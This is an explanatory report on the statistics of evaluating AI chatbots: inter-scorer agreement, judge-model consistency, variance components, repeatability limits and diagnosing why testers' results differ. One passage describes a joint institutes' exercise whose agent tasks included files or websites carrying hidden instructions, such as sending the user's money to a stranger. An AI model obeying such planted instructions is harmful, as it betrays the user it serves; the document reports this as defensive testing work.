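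Now suppose the model is better, and Dana and Eli both pass 88 answers, both fail 2 and still disagree on 10. They agree on 90% as before, but kappa drops to 0.23. They agree on only two of the 12 answers that at least one of them failed. Kappa depends on how common failures are, so the organiser should report the four counts with it. If the scorers then clarify the criteria, they should rescore every answer using the new version and report the kappa from before their discussion, since discussion makes people agree.

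### The institutes' exercise on fraud and data leakage

The best example of scoring across many institutions is the third joint exercise of the international network of AI institutes, in which nine of its ten members took part in 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and one on cybersecurity. For fraud and leaks, the institutes tested two models as agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Human annotators and two other models judged the results.

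The tasks put the agents in three kinds of situation. In some, the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others, the request was harmless but a file or website contained a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest involved harmless requests that were vague or risky, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password. The criteria depended on the situation, so refusing was a pass when the user asked for something harmful and a fail when the request was harmless. The organisers at first described only failures to the judge models, but the judges then labelled some successful outcomes as failures too, so the organisers added definitions of success.

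Singapore ran the main tests, and each of the other institutes annotated one to three languages. France and South Korea also ran variations, such as using other models and temperatures. The institutes translated a shared set of tasks instead of writing their own prompts, and the main results come from one run per model and language. This part of the exercise therefore provides more evidence about scoring than about how independent users affect a model.

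The two judge models often disagreed with people on whether an agent had passed a task. One disagreed on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement tended to be highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. People marked only about 35% of the tasks as passed on average, so a judge that marked every task as failed would have disagreed with them about as often as these judges did in their worst languages.

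The judges were usually too lenient. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, human annotators failed it for partial compliance, but the judges sometimes passed it because it had not finished. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still labelled the outcome an outright refusal. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

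The human scores were not perfect either. Annotators disagreed about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name, and whether unblocking a website is always unsafe. Some used the label "NA" more readily than others, who preferred to choose between pass and fail. Because different people annotated different languages, a gap between two languages may partly reflect the annotators' habits. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's English annotations, but this helps only with English. If bilingual scorers marked a common set of answers, it would help to separate differences between scorers from differences between languages.

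The institutes kept the judge models' verdicts off the main annotation sheet so that people would not simply follow them. They made this improvement after feedback from the previous exercise, and any organiser can copy it.

### How often judge models contradict themselves

A judge model can give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari had four judges compare each pair of answers ten times at temperature 0. The chance that two runs of the same comparison disagreed ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

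A minority of cases are very unstable, which these averages don't show. On one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of all pairs of runs disagreed. A seven-to-three split gives a similar rate, with 21 of the 45 pairs disagreeing.

Models seem to judge more consistently when the question is narrow. Smyth and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether an agent that had not finished its review admitted this, left it out or falsely claimed to have read everything. They repeated each of 774 judgements eight times, and the verdicts were unanimous in 91.1% of cases. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or only omitted the gap. Clearer criteria might sharpen that distinction. This task is closer to scoring against fixed criteria than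 Ayyagari's comparisons are.

Older and smaller judges can be much less stable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini choose between two good answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority, and it took 11 votes to recover the 50-vote result with 95% probability. These figures overstate random variation, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers and both judges were sensitive to order. The two judges chose the same winner on 76% of questions, with a kappa of only 0.51.

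### What repetition and human checks repair

Taking the majority of several verdicts corrects random errors but not systematic ones. If a judge is right about an answer 80% of the time and its runs are independent, the majority of five verdicts is right 94% of the time. If the judge misinterprets the answer and is right only 20% of the time, the majority is right 6% of the time.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) shows that a judge model can be consistent but inaccurate. Two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. They gave the same score all three times for 97.3% and 92.3% of the answers. However, their scores correlated with the average of nine human raters at only 0.28 and 0.34, and were 23 and 10 points too high on average. The human raters correlated with one another at 0.97, so disagreement between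 people doesn't explain the gap. Both judges are old, but *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) similarly found that a judge's repeated annotations in five African languages matched one another far better than they matched people's.

Adding different judges helps less than expected because judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave three language models 84 cases that one judge had gotten wrong with high confidence. Of their 252 verdicts, 218 repeated the error, compared with about 121 expected if the judges had erred independently. In most of these cases, a majority vote would have confirmed the wrong verdict.

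The model under test should not be its own judge. In Ayyagari's comparisons, only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked itself above the open-weight model Qwen3-235B, while all three Claude judges preferred Qwen. This may be favouritism, but some answers had been cut off, and the judges may have treated those differently. Choosing a judge that agrees with its own earlier output does not help either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that models whose evaluations were more consistent with their own answers also reproduced more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed.

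Systematic errors therefore require human checks. The network of institutes recommends comparing automated scores with human ones on a representative sample. The sample must include answers the judge passed, because a lenient judge passes answers that should fail. If a judge passes 900 answers and people find no failures in a random 100 of them, about 3% of the 900, or 27 answers, could still be failures. People should also check every answer on which the judge's repeated verdicts differ, but should exclude those answers from the estimate of its error rate because they are unusually difficult.

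The human scores can also correct the overall pass rate, an approach described in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). Suppose the sample shows that the judge passes 95% of good answers (its *sensitivity*) and fails 70% of bad ones (its *specificity*). It then wrongly passes 30% of bad answers. If the true pass rate is θ, the judge will report

0.95θ + 0.30(1 − θ)

A reported rate of 69% therefore corresponds to a true rate of 60%. The correction divides by 0.95 − 0.30 = 0.65, so an error of one point in the reported rate becomes about 1.5 points in the corrected one. This magnification is larger when the judge is less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against applying one correction to several models without justification. Applying one correction to testers who write in different languages calls for the same caution, since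 the judges in the joint exercise were much less accurate in some languages than in others.

### Verifying a reported failure

Suppose Carla reports that the chatbot promised her 510 euros. The organiser first reads the saved exchange to check that she gave the necessary facts and that the answer fails the criteria. Carla then sends the same prompt in, say, 20 new chats. The organiser chose this prompt because it had failed, which may have been chance, so only the new runs should count towards the failure rate.

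A failure that does not recur may still be real, since even 20 reruns can miss one that happens in 10% of runs. The saved exchange is still evidence that it happened once, so testers should report it as "1 of 5 original runs, 0 of 20 reruns" instead of dismissing it.

After everyone has handed in their answers, a second tester sends Carla's exact prompt from their own account. Waiting until then keeps the testers independent. If Carla gets the failure in 14 of 20 reruns and Ana gets it in 12 of 20, the problem is not confined to Carla's account. If Ana never gets it, the organiser should compare their configurations before doubting Carla. Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files and found that the same version of DeepSeek missed 61% of them when one company hosted it and 42% when another did.

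The organiser can then group the verified failures by what the answers got wrong. Carla's 510 euros and a promise to refund a 200-euro room in full both belong under "promises more than the limit allows", even if the prompts have nothing in common. An answer that reaches 510 euros by adding up the nights incorrectly belongs in a different group. Two people should sort the failures separately and compare their groups. They should link each group to the original answers so that others can check it.

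The record should also distinguish finding a failure from confirming it. When Ana reproduces the error with Carla's prompt, she has not found it independently. Counting her as a second finder would make the failure look more widespread among users and lower the estimate of how many failure types nobody has found.

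## Measuring how much variation comes from the model and how much from its users

Suppose the answers Ana gets from a model score 7.1 out of 10 on average and Ben's score 6.4. Ben's wording may be the reason, but two batches of answers to the same prompts would also differ a little by chance. To measure each effect, the organiser splits the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source, such as tasks, testers or repeated runs. According to *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the method belongs to generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to separate the effects of examiners, tasks and occasions on a candidate's score.

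The calculation requires a crossed design and at least two runs of each prompt. With only one run, it is impossible to tell whether a bad answer is due to a prompt poorly suited to the task or to chance.

### The variance model

The model treats each score as a sum:

score = mean + task + tester + tester-by-task interaction + run error

The mean is the average of all the scores. The task term is how much easier or harder a task is than average, across all testers. The tester term is how much better or worse the model's answers to one tester are than average, across all tasks. The interaction term covers cases such as a tester whose wording fails on one kind of task but works on others. The run error is the difference between the score of a single answer and the average score of many answers to the same prompt.

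For example, suppose the mean score is 6. The hotel bill is a hard task, which lowers the score by 1.5 points, and Ben's answers are slightly worse than average, which lowers it by another 0.3. These two effects predict a score of 4.2. But Ben likes to paste in whole documents, which works for a taxi receipt but works badly for a hotel bill. This interaction lowers the score by another 0.8, so the answers to his prompt average 3.4. If one of those answers scores 4.0, its run error is +0.6.

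All the terms except the mean are *random effects*. The model treats the testers as a sample of possible users and estimates how much such users vary, rather than whether Ana is better than Ben. It assumes that the terms are independent, so their variances add up to the variance of a single score:

σ²_total = σ²_task + σ²_tester + σ²_interaction + σ²_run

The run variance comes from the model alone, because the input stays the same. The tester and interaction variances depend both on differences in what users write and on how strongly the model reacts to those differences.

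Scoring adds variation too. An inconsistent scorer increases the run variance. If a single judge model is too lenient with everyone, all the scores rise together, and this doesn't show up in any of the variance components. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models assess 141 answers from a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions alone accounted for less than 0.5%. An organiser who uses several judges should therefore add a term for them.

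### A worked example

Five testers each write one prompt for each of 10 tasks and run it 4 times. Scorers rate the 200 answers from 0 to 10.

The calculation starts with four *mean squares*. For the task mean square, the organiser averages the 20 scores for each task, finds the variance of the ten averages and multiplies it by 20, because the average of 20 independent scores has a twentieth of the variance of one score. The tester mean square works the same way, with five averages of 40 scores each. The run mean square is the variance among the four runs of a prompt, averaged over all 50 prompts. The interaction mean square measures how far the 50 prompts' averages differ from the values expected from the task and tester averages. If only chance affected the scores, all four mean squares would be about equal.

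In this invented example they are far from equal:

| Source | Mean square | What it estimates | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 43 | σ²_run + 4σ²_interaction + 20σ²_task | (43 − 3)/20 = 2.0 |
| Tester | 11 | σ²_run + 4σ²_interaction + 40σ²_tester | (11 − 3)/40 = 0.2 |
| Interaction | 3 | σ²_run + 4σ²_interaction | (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 |
| Run | 1 | σ²_run | 1.0 |

The testers' averages would differ somewhat even if no tester were better than another overall, because interactions and run errors do not cancel out completely. The interaction mean square of 3 measures this effect. The organiser subtracts it from 11 and divides the remaining 8 by the 40 scores per tester, which gives 0.2.

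The components add up to 3.7. Tasks account for 54% of this, runs for 27%, the interaction between tester and task for 14%, and testers for 5%. Among answers to the same task, tasks contribute nothing and the total falls to 1.7. The model's randomness accounts for 59% of that and the user for 41%. Most of the user's share comes from the interaction, so the organiser should look for combinations of tester and task that went wrong rather than for a bad prompter.

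*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses the same calculation to separate the effect of a model from that of the instrument used to measure its preferences. An overall component for models could not be estimated from its data, because standardising the scores within each instrument set that component to zero. If an organiser adjusts each tester's scores to the same average, the tester component will also be zero.

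Subtraction can also give a negative variance estimate, for instance when the tester mean square is smaller than the interaction mean square. Analysts usually set such an estimate to zero, which means that the data show no overall difference between testers, although one may still exist.

The R package lme4 can do the whole calculation with the formula `score ~ 1 + (1|task) + (1|tester) + (1|task:tester)`, where the leftover variance is the run component. This method also works when some answers are missing. In a simulation in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, deleting 3% of the ratings at random changed no component by more than 0.001.

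Five testers are too few for a precise estimate of how much testers vary. The estimated tester variance is 0.2, and Satterthwaite's standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 6.8. With 12 testers and the same estimates, the interval would be about 0.08 to 1.0. The tutorial has the same problem with its three models, estimating their variance as 0.077 with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. It recommends six to ten wordings for a more stable estimate of how much prompts vary.

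### Repeatability and reproducibility limits

Standard deviations are easier to interpret than variances because they are in points. The *repeatability standard deviation* describes one tester repeating one prompt, so it includes only run error:

s_r = √1.0 = 1.0

The *reproducibility standard deviation* describes different testers giving the model the same task. It adds the tester and interaction variances:

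s_R = √(0.2 + 0.5 + 1.0) = √1.7 ≈ 1.30

Neither figure includes the task variance, because both measure differences between answers to the same task. ASTM's between-laboratory variance, s_L², corresponds to 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7.

From these, the organiser can work out how far apart two single answers should be. The difference between two independent answers has twice the variance of one, so its standard deviation is √2 times as large. About 95% of values from a normal distribution lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, and 1.96 × √2 is about 2.8. ISO has a standard method for calculating the resulting limits:

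repeatability limit = 2.8 × 1.0 = 2.8 points

reproducibility limit = 2.8 × 1.304 ≈ 3.65 points

If Ana runs her hotel prompt twice, the two scores should differ by more than 2.8 points only about one time in 20. If Ana and Ben each run their own prompt once, the same threshold is 3.65 points. So a 3-point difference would be surprising between two of Ana's runs, but not between one of hers and one of Ben's.

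Averaging several runs reduces the variation between runs but not the variation between users. With averages of four runs, the repeatability limit falls by half, to 1.4. The reproducibility limit falls only to 2.8 × √(0.7 + 1.0/4) ≈ 2.7, and no number of runs could bring it below 2.3. These limits assume that scores are roughly normally distributed, which is a poor assumption if many answers get 0 or 10.

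### More testers or more runs?

The variance components also show how to spend a larger budget. Suppose the organiser wants the model's average score on exactly these ten tasks, for users in general. The tasks are then *fixed*, so their differences in difficulty add no uncertainty. The squared standard error of the mean is

σ²_tester/5 + σ²_interaction/50 + σ²_run/200 = 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.055

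and the standard error is √0.055 ≈ 0.235. Doubling the testers halves all three terms and cuts it to 0.166. Doubling the runs halves only the last term, which was already the smallest, and cuts it to 0.229. Both options require 400 answers instead of 200.

Adding testers also reduces the number of standard errors a confidence interval has to cover. With five testers, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors, or 0.65 points, on either side of the mean. With ten, it extends 2.26 standard errors, or 0.38 points.

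The result changes if the organiser wants to know how the model does on travel questions in general and chose these ten as examples. The task variance then adds 2.0/10 = 0.2 to the squared standard error:

| Design | Answers | Standard error, these tasks only | Standard error, tasks like these |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tasks, 5 testers, 4 runs | 200 | 0.235 | 0.505 |
| 10 tasks, 5 testers, 8 runs | 400 | 0.229 | 0.502 |
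| 10 tasks, 10 testers, 4 runs | 400 | 0.166 | 0.477 |
| 20 tasks, 5 testers, 4 runs | 400 | not comparable | 0.384 |

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on evaluation statistics, makes the same distinction. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so an organiser has to decide which to report.

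Extra runs also made little difference in the tutorial's example, which uses a coefficient from 0 to 1 to measure how well the scores separate better responses from worse ones. Going from one run to five with a single prompt and model raised the coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, whereas using four prompts once each raised it to 0.84. The data were simulated using variances chosen for the example, so these figures illustrate the calculation and are not evidence about real models.

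There is evidence that estimating the average score over a whole test takes few repeats. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, asked six models questions about compass directions and calculated how much the overall score would change if someone repeated the test. At a temperature of 0 with a fixed seed, they rarely needed more than three repeats to get an interval no wider than one percentage point. They did not vary the wording, so their intervals don't measure differences between users.

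The 200 answers are not independent, because each user gave many of them; Ben alone gave 40. Treating them as independent is a tempting mistake, and would give a standard error of √(1.7/200) ≈ 0.092, less than half the correct 0.235. More data can make this mistake worse. Messing used judge models to score matches from Chatbot Arena, now LMArena, and calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt. With 2,000 matches, only 78% of the intervals contained the average over all the judges and prompts, because they had narrowed around the result for a single combination.

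### Pass/fail scores

Adding up effects works badly when each answer either passes or fails. In the earlier invented table, Ana had 5, 5 and 1 correct answers out of five on the hotel bill, taxi fare and lost receipt. Her average is 3.67, everyone's average for the taxi fare is 4.67, and the overall average is 2.56. Without an interaction term, adding the effects would predict 3.67 + 4.67 − 2.56 = 5.78 correct answers for Ana's taxi fare. That is impossible with only five answers, so the interaction term would have to correct for it.

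A *generalized linear mixed model*, which NIST recommends considering for benchmarks, avoids this by adding up effects on the log-odds of a pass:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = mean + task + tester + interaction

*p* is the probability that one run passes, and it stays between 0 and 1 whatever the sum on the right. An effect of −1 lowers a 73% pass rate to 50% but a 95% pass rate only to 88%, because a weak prompt does less harm on an easy task. The equation has no separate term for run error because the variance of a single pass/fail result is always *p*(1 − *p*).

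The R function `glmer` fits this model. A tester who passes all five runs would have infinite log-odds if analysed alone, but the model pulls such extreme estimates towards the average, which is reasonable after only five runs. The variance shares depend on the scale. In Messing's analysis of MMLU, the terms involving prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance on the ordinary scale and 6.1% on the log-odds scale.

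Very different patterns of results can produce the same average pass rate. NIST describes two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%, one on reading simple tables and the other on deciding whether arguments were logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the tables, but the models were more consistent when they repeated the same table question. In a round-robin test, variation between questions would be a task effect, and variation between repeated runs of the same question would be run error.

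The repeatability and reproducibility limits make little sense for passes and fails, because two results can differ only by 0 or 1. Reporting how often two answers get the same verdict is clearer. On the hotel bill, the model passed all 5 of Ana's runs, 2 of Ben's and 1 of Carla's. Each tester's five runs form ten pairs. All ten of Ana's pairs match, as do four of Ben's and six of Carla's, which makes 20 out of 30, or 67%. Pairing each answer with every answer from the other testers gives 29 matches out of 75, or 39%. The difference of 28 percentage points comes from who asked. On the taxi fare, where the scores were 5, 5 and 4, both rates are 87%, so nothing suggests that the tester mattered.

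For scores with a few ordered levels, such as 1 to 5, the ordinary model is usually adequate if most scores are near the middle of the scale. If many are at the top or bottom, the tutorial advises checking the result against a model designed for ordered categories.

### Physicians' prompts for triage

Two studies of ChatGPT by Jeffrey Franc and colleagues are the closest published precedents for a round-robin test. Both used a *gauge study*, a method from industrial quality control in which several inspectors repeatedly measure the same parts with the same tool. The models they tested are long out of date.

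For *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, five physicians wrote nine prompts without consulting one another. Each prompt asked GPT-4 to sort casualties into four colour codes: red for immediate treatment, yellow for delayed treatment, green for people who can walk and black for those not expected to survive. In September 2023, a script combined every prompt with each of 391 patient descriptions and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 35,190 queries.

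Differences between the patients accounted for 81% of the variation in the codes, repeated use of the same prompt for 14%, and differences between prompts for about 4%. The paper concludes that how a prompt is written has less effect than the variation within ChatGPT itself.

The earlier study used the same approach for emergency department triage, with six prompts from five physicians, 61 cases and 30 runs of each combination. Repeated use accounted for 21% of the variation and differences between prompts for 4%. The overall accuracy was 47.5%. (The disaster paper quotes different figures for this study.)

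The disaster study's other results look very different from those percentages, which suggest that the user hardly matters. Accuracy ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best. Only 27 of the 391 patients got the same code in every run of every prompt. Even with the same prompt, all ten runs agreed for only 49.3% of the combinations of prompt and patient.

The design differs from a full round-robin test. Some physicians wrote more than one prompt, so the nine prompts came from fewer than nine independent users. The script ran every prompt through the same interface and added the same instruction to reply with only a colour, which removed differences in configuration and answer format. It also supplied the patient descriptions, so no physician could leave out a symptom. All of this probably reduced the differences between prompts. The paper calls the nine prompts a convenience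 sample, too weak to support statistically valid conclusions about their influence.

An organiser can have every tester write two prompts for each task, some time apart, so that the statistical model can separate differences between people from differences between one person's attempts. If each tester writes only one prompt per task, the interaction term combines the two.

### How a 4% share can hide a 25-point gap

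Single answers vary so much that even a large difference between prompts accounts for little of the total variance. If the triage codes are scored as right or wrong, an overall accuracy of 63.9% gives a single score a variance of 0.639 × 0.361 ≈ 0.231. The nine prompts' accuracies have a standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points, or a variance of about 0.0076. The prompts therefore account for only about 3% of the variance, although accuracy is about 25 percentage points higher with the best prompt than with the worst.

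Another weakness of the study's 4% is that it is based on the codes themselves, not on whether they were correct. If one patient should be yellow (coded 2) and another green (coded 3), a prompt that gets both right and a prompt that swaps them have the same average code, 2.5. Comparing averages would therefore show no difference between the two prompts. The interaction term would show the difference, but the study doesn't report it.

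A share of the total variance also depends on how much the tasks vary. In the worked example, the tester and interaction variances add up to 0.7, or 19% of the total of 3.7. If the task variance were 0.3 instead of 2.0, the same 0.7 would be 35% of the total, and if it were 12.3, it would be 5%. The reproducibility limit would be 3.65 points in all three cases. Task variance is very large when the tasks are patients who range from those who can walk to those expected to die.

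Cut-offs for shares can also mislead anyone who doesn't check whether they refer to the variance or the standard deviation. The disaster paper cites a guideline that considers a measuring tool adequate for general use if repeatability and reproducibility together are below 10%, and inadequate if they are above 30%. The two add up to about 18% of the variance, which would be acceptable for low-risk uses. But as a share of the standard deviation they come to √0.18, or about 42%, which would fail.

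One unusual prompt can greatly change the share of variance that comes from prompts. Messing gave models MMLU questions with four prompts, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before they reached one. Messing excluded it because the prompts were supposed to require the same answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. In a round-robin test of ordinary use, the fifth prompt would belong in the data, since users often forget to specify a format.

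Other researchers have found that wording accounts for a much larger share of the variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) tests models on questions altered by typos, paraphrases and other changes that preserve the meaning, and Messing reports that these changes explained nearly half of the variance in performance. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had 12 models suggest uses for a plastic bottle, with ten prompts and 100 runs of each. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs for 11%. For the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4% of the variance and repeated runs for 34%.

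Those figures include differences between the 12 models, which a round-robin test of one model would not have. Without those differences, the prompts and their interaction with the model would account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in the number of ideas. Whether wording or chance matters more in the same answers therefore depends on what the scorers measure. Some of the prompts also changed the task, for example by telling the model to take on a highly creative persona.

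An organiser should therefore publish the variances, the two limits and each tester's pass rate alongside any percentages. The pass rates would have shown the problem with the triage prompts immediately.

### When repeatability depends on the user

The variance model so far uses a single run variance for every user, which assumes that repeatability is a fixed property of the language model. The triage data cast doubt on this assumption. The difference between the highest and lowest of the ten codes for each patient averaged 0.36 with the most repeatable prompt and 1.27 with the least repeatable. The most repeatable prompt had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine, at 54.4%.

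More recent models show the same dependence. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, Kopka and Feufel (2026) tested ten ChatGPT models on 45 descriptions that real patients had posted online. The models had to recommend emergency care, an ordinary medical appointment or self-care. The default prompt only asked for the classification. A second prompt told the model to compare the case with typical ones and imagine how the usual decision would work out, and a third told it to form an interpretation, question it and revise it if needed. Each model answered each case ten times with each prompt, giving 13,500 answers.

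With the default prompt, GPT-4.1's repeated answers agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.96. Kappa fell to 0.78 with the prompt about typical cases and to 0.66 with the one about revising interpretations. Someone who tested only the default prompt would have concluded that the model's answers were highly repeatable.

The prompts that produced less repeatable answers also produced more accurate ones. GPT-4.1 was right 64.4% of the time with the default prompt and about 72% with each of the other two. With the default prompt, it never recommended self-care for the 13 patients who didn't need a doctor, so it was consistently wrong about them. With the other prompts, it recommended self-care in 44% and 39% of the runs for those patients, which improved its accuracy but also made its answers vary.

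Although the average improved, GPT-4.1's accuracy on emergencies fell from 100% to 80% with the prompt about revising interpretations. That is 4 wrong answers out of 20, from only two emergency cases, so it is weak evidence of a general risk. But an interaction between wording and task would capture this kind of failure.

The effect on repeatability was not the same for every model:

| Model | Default prompt | Typical cases | Revising interpretations |
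|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| o3 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

Of these five models, only the last two reason before they answer. One plausible explanation is that the longer prompts made the first three write out an analysis, in which early random choices could lead to different conclusions. The reasoning models would already have worked through the case with the default prompt, so the instruction changed less. Kopka and Feufel did not test this. Across all ten models, the median kappa was similar for the three prompts (0.77, 0.72 and 0.75), so an average over models would have hidden the drop for GPT-4.1.

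This study is less like a round-robin test than the triage studies are, because the researchers wrote all three prompts to compare ways of reasoning, and no patients chose their own words. Its results show that changing the prompt can alter repeatability, but they do not measure how much repeatability varies among ordinary users.

Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility*, also found that repeatability varied with the prompt. They tested three older models on 518 medical exam questions and 90 rare disease cases, with prompts asking for five styles of reasoning, and ran each combination 100 times. ChatGPT-4's answers were most alike in meaning when the prompt asked for reasoning with probabilities. Neither repeatability nor reproducibility correlated with the accuracy of the diagnoses. Shyr and colleagues, like Dalla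 Pria and colleagues later, compared averages of many answers to measure reproducibility, so their score cannot replace the reproducibility standard deviation here.

The organiser should therefore calculate a repeatability standard deviation for each tester before pooling them. Suppose four of the five testers in the worked example have a run variance of 0.5 and Carla's is 3.0. The average variance is still 1.0, so the pooled repeatability limit is still 2.8 points. But the limit should be about 2.0 for the other four and 4.8 for Carla. If Carla got scores of 8 and 4 from the same prompt, an organiser using the pooled limit would suspect that something had changed between the runs, even though a difference of 4 points is normal for her prompts.

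## Finding out why testers got different results

A large tester or interaction variance shows that the results depend on who ran the test, but not why. The testers can find out in four steps:

1. Compare their configurations.
2. Exchange saved answers and score them again.
3. Exchange prompts and run them again.
4. Change one factor at a time.

The first two steps take little work because they need no new answers from the model. All four should wait until everyone has handed in their results.

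### Comparing configurations

The organiser compares the testers' records and lists every difference in configuration and date. If the testers scored their own answers, the list should include the version of the scoring program. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends keeping the logs of any judge model.

Published evaluations rarely contain enough detail to compare testers' settings. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) analysed about 102,000 published results. The output limit was missing for 95.6% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, and the temperature for 93.9%. In 94 of 181 groups of scores that came from more than one organisation, the scores diverged by more than 5%. Some of those gaps may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, but outsiders can't tell which ones without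 the settings.

The host is especially worth checking. *Token Arena* compared 19 services running the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, and their scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%. Results can also differ when testers run the model on their own hardware. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study by Pape and colleagues that ran one model with five different *inference engines*, the programs that execute a model. Prompts, settings and hardware stayed the same, but accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems, varied by 16.6 percentage points.

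Saved answers can also show whether an output limit was too low. Verma tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the GSM8K problems with several limits. When the limit rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, the share of answers cut off fell from 59.2% to 0.2%, and accuracy rose from 51.6% to 93.2%. If many of one tester's answers end in mid-sentence and another's do not, the first tester's limit was probably too low.

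### Rescoring saved answers

Suppose Ana's and Ben's teams each ask the chatbot the same 200 travel questions and score the answers with their own programs. Ana's team reports 90% correct and Ben's reports 96%. When Ben's program scores the answers Ana's team saved, it marks 95% of them correct. The answers are the same, so the difference in scoring explains five of the six percentage points between the teams.

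Before the teams correct Ana's score, people should read the answers the two programs disagree on. Ana's program may look for a number followed by "euros" and miss "€450". But Ben's program could be at fault if it passes any answer that contains 450, even when the chatbot goes on to tell the employee to claim 510.

Ana's program should also score Ben's answers. If it passes 91% of them, it is about five points stricter than Ben's program on both sets. If it passes 96%, it is stricter only on the answers to Ana's prompts. Perhaps Ben's team asked for "the amount in euros", which produces the format Ana's program expects. In that case, the prompts affected the score but not whether employees got the right amount.

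The remaining difference of one percentage point is too small to investigate. Suppose that, by Ben's scoring, both teams got correct answers to 186 questions, only Ana's team did on four, only Ben's did on six, and neither did on the last four. The ten questions on which the teams differ split six to four, and ten coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about three times in four.

Differences in scoring methods can change a result by much more than five points. Verma saved one set of Qwen3-8B's answers and applied three rules for finding the final number, which gave accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) reports that a model scored 20.8% on a set of civics questions when software searched its text for an option letter, and 93.9% when the software read a marked answer box. The text search once picked out the letter "W", which was not one of the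 options.

Two scoring programs often give different scores only when a model doesn't answer in the expected format. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, rescored saved answers from five models that interpret images. On a test about defects in industrial parts, switching between two scoring rules changed the accuracy of two models by 21 and 22 points. The other three had replied with clear option letters, and their scores did not change. Two testers could therefore use incompatible programs for months without noticing, until one of them wrote prompts that produced less clearly formatted answers.

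Both rules scored some replies wrongly. One matched each reply to the option with the closest spelling, so it counted "The object is a nail" as "Yes" to a question about whether the part was defective. The other failed every reply without a recognisable letter. Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 replies that did not follow the format. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, but the first rule passed 72%. The second rule failed the 17% in which the model had given the correct answer in words. If Ana's team adopted Ben's program just to make the scores match, both could make the same mistake.

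The teams should also check that they divide by the same number of answers when calculating scores. One cybersecurity benchmark leaves out answers that its software can't read. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) counted them, giving each the largest possible error, which lowered scores by up to 85.4 points.

### Exchanging prompts and running them again

Any gap that remains after rescoring comes from the answers themselves. Each tester now runs the other's prompts in their own configuration, and both rerun their own prompts in case the model has changed since the test. Suppose Ana and Carla do this for the hotel bill, with 20 runs of each combination:

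| Prompt | Correct in Ana's configuration | Correct in Carla's configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's | 19 | 18 |
| Carla's | 5 | 4 |

Carla's prompt fails in both configurations, so the cause is the prompt. If both prompts had worked for Ana and failed for Carla, the cause would have been the configuration. If only Carla's prompt in Carla's configuration had failed, the cause would have been the combination of the two. For example, her app might remember an earlier conversation about her colleague, and the chatbot might use it only when she mentions the colleague again.

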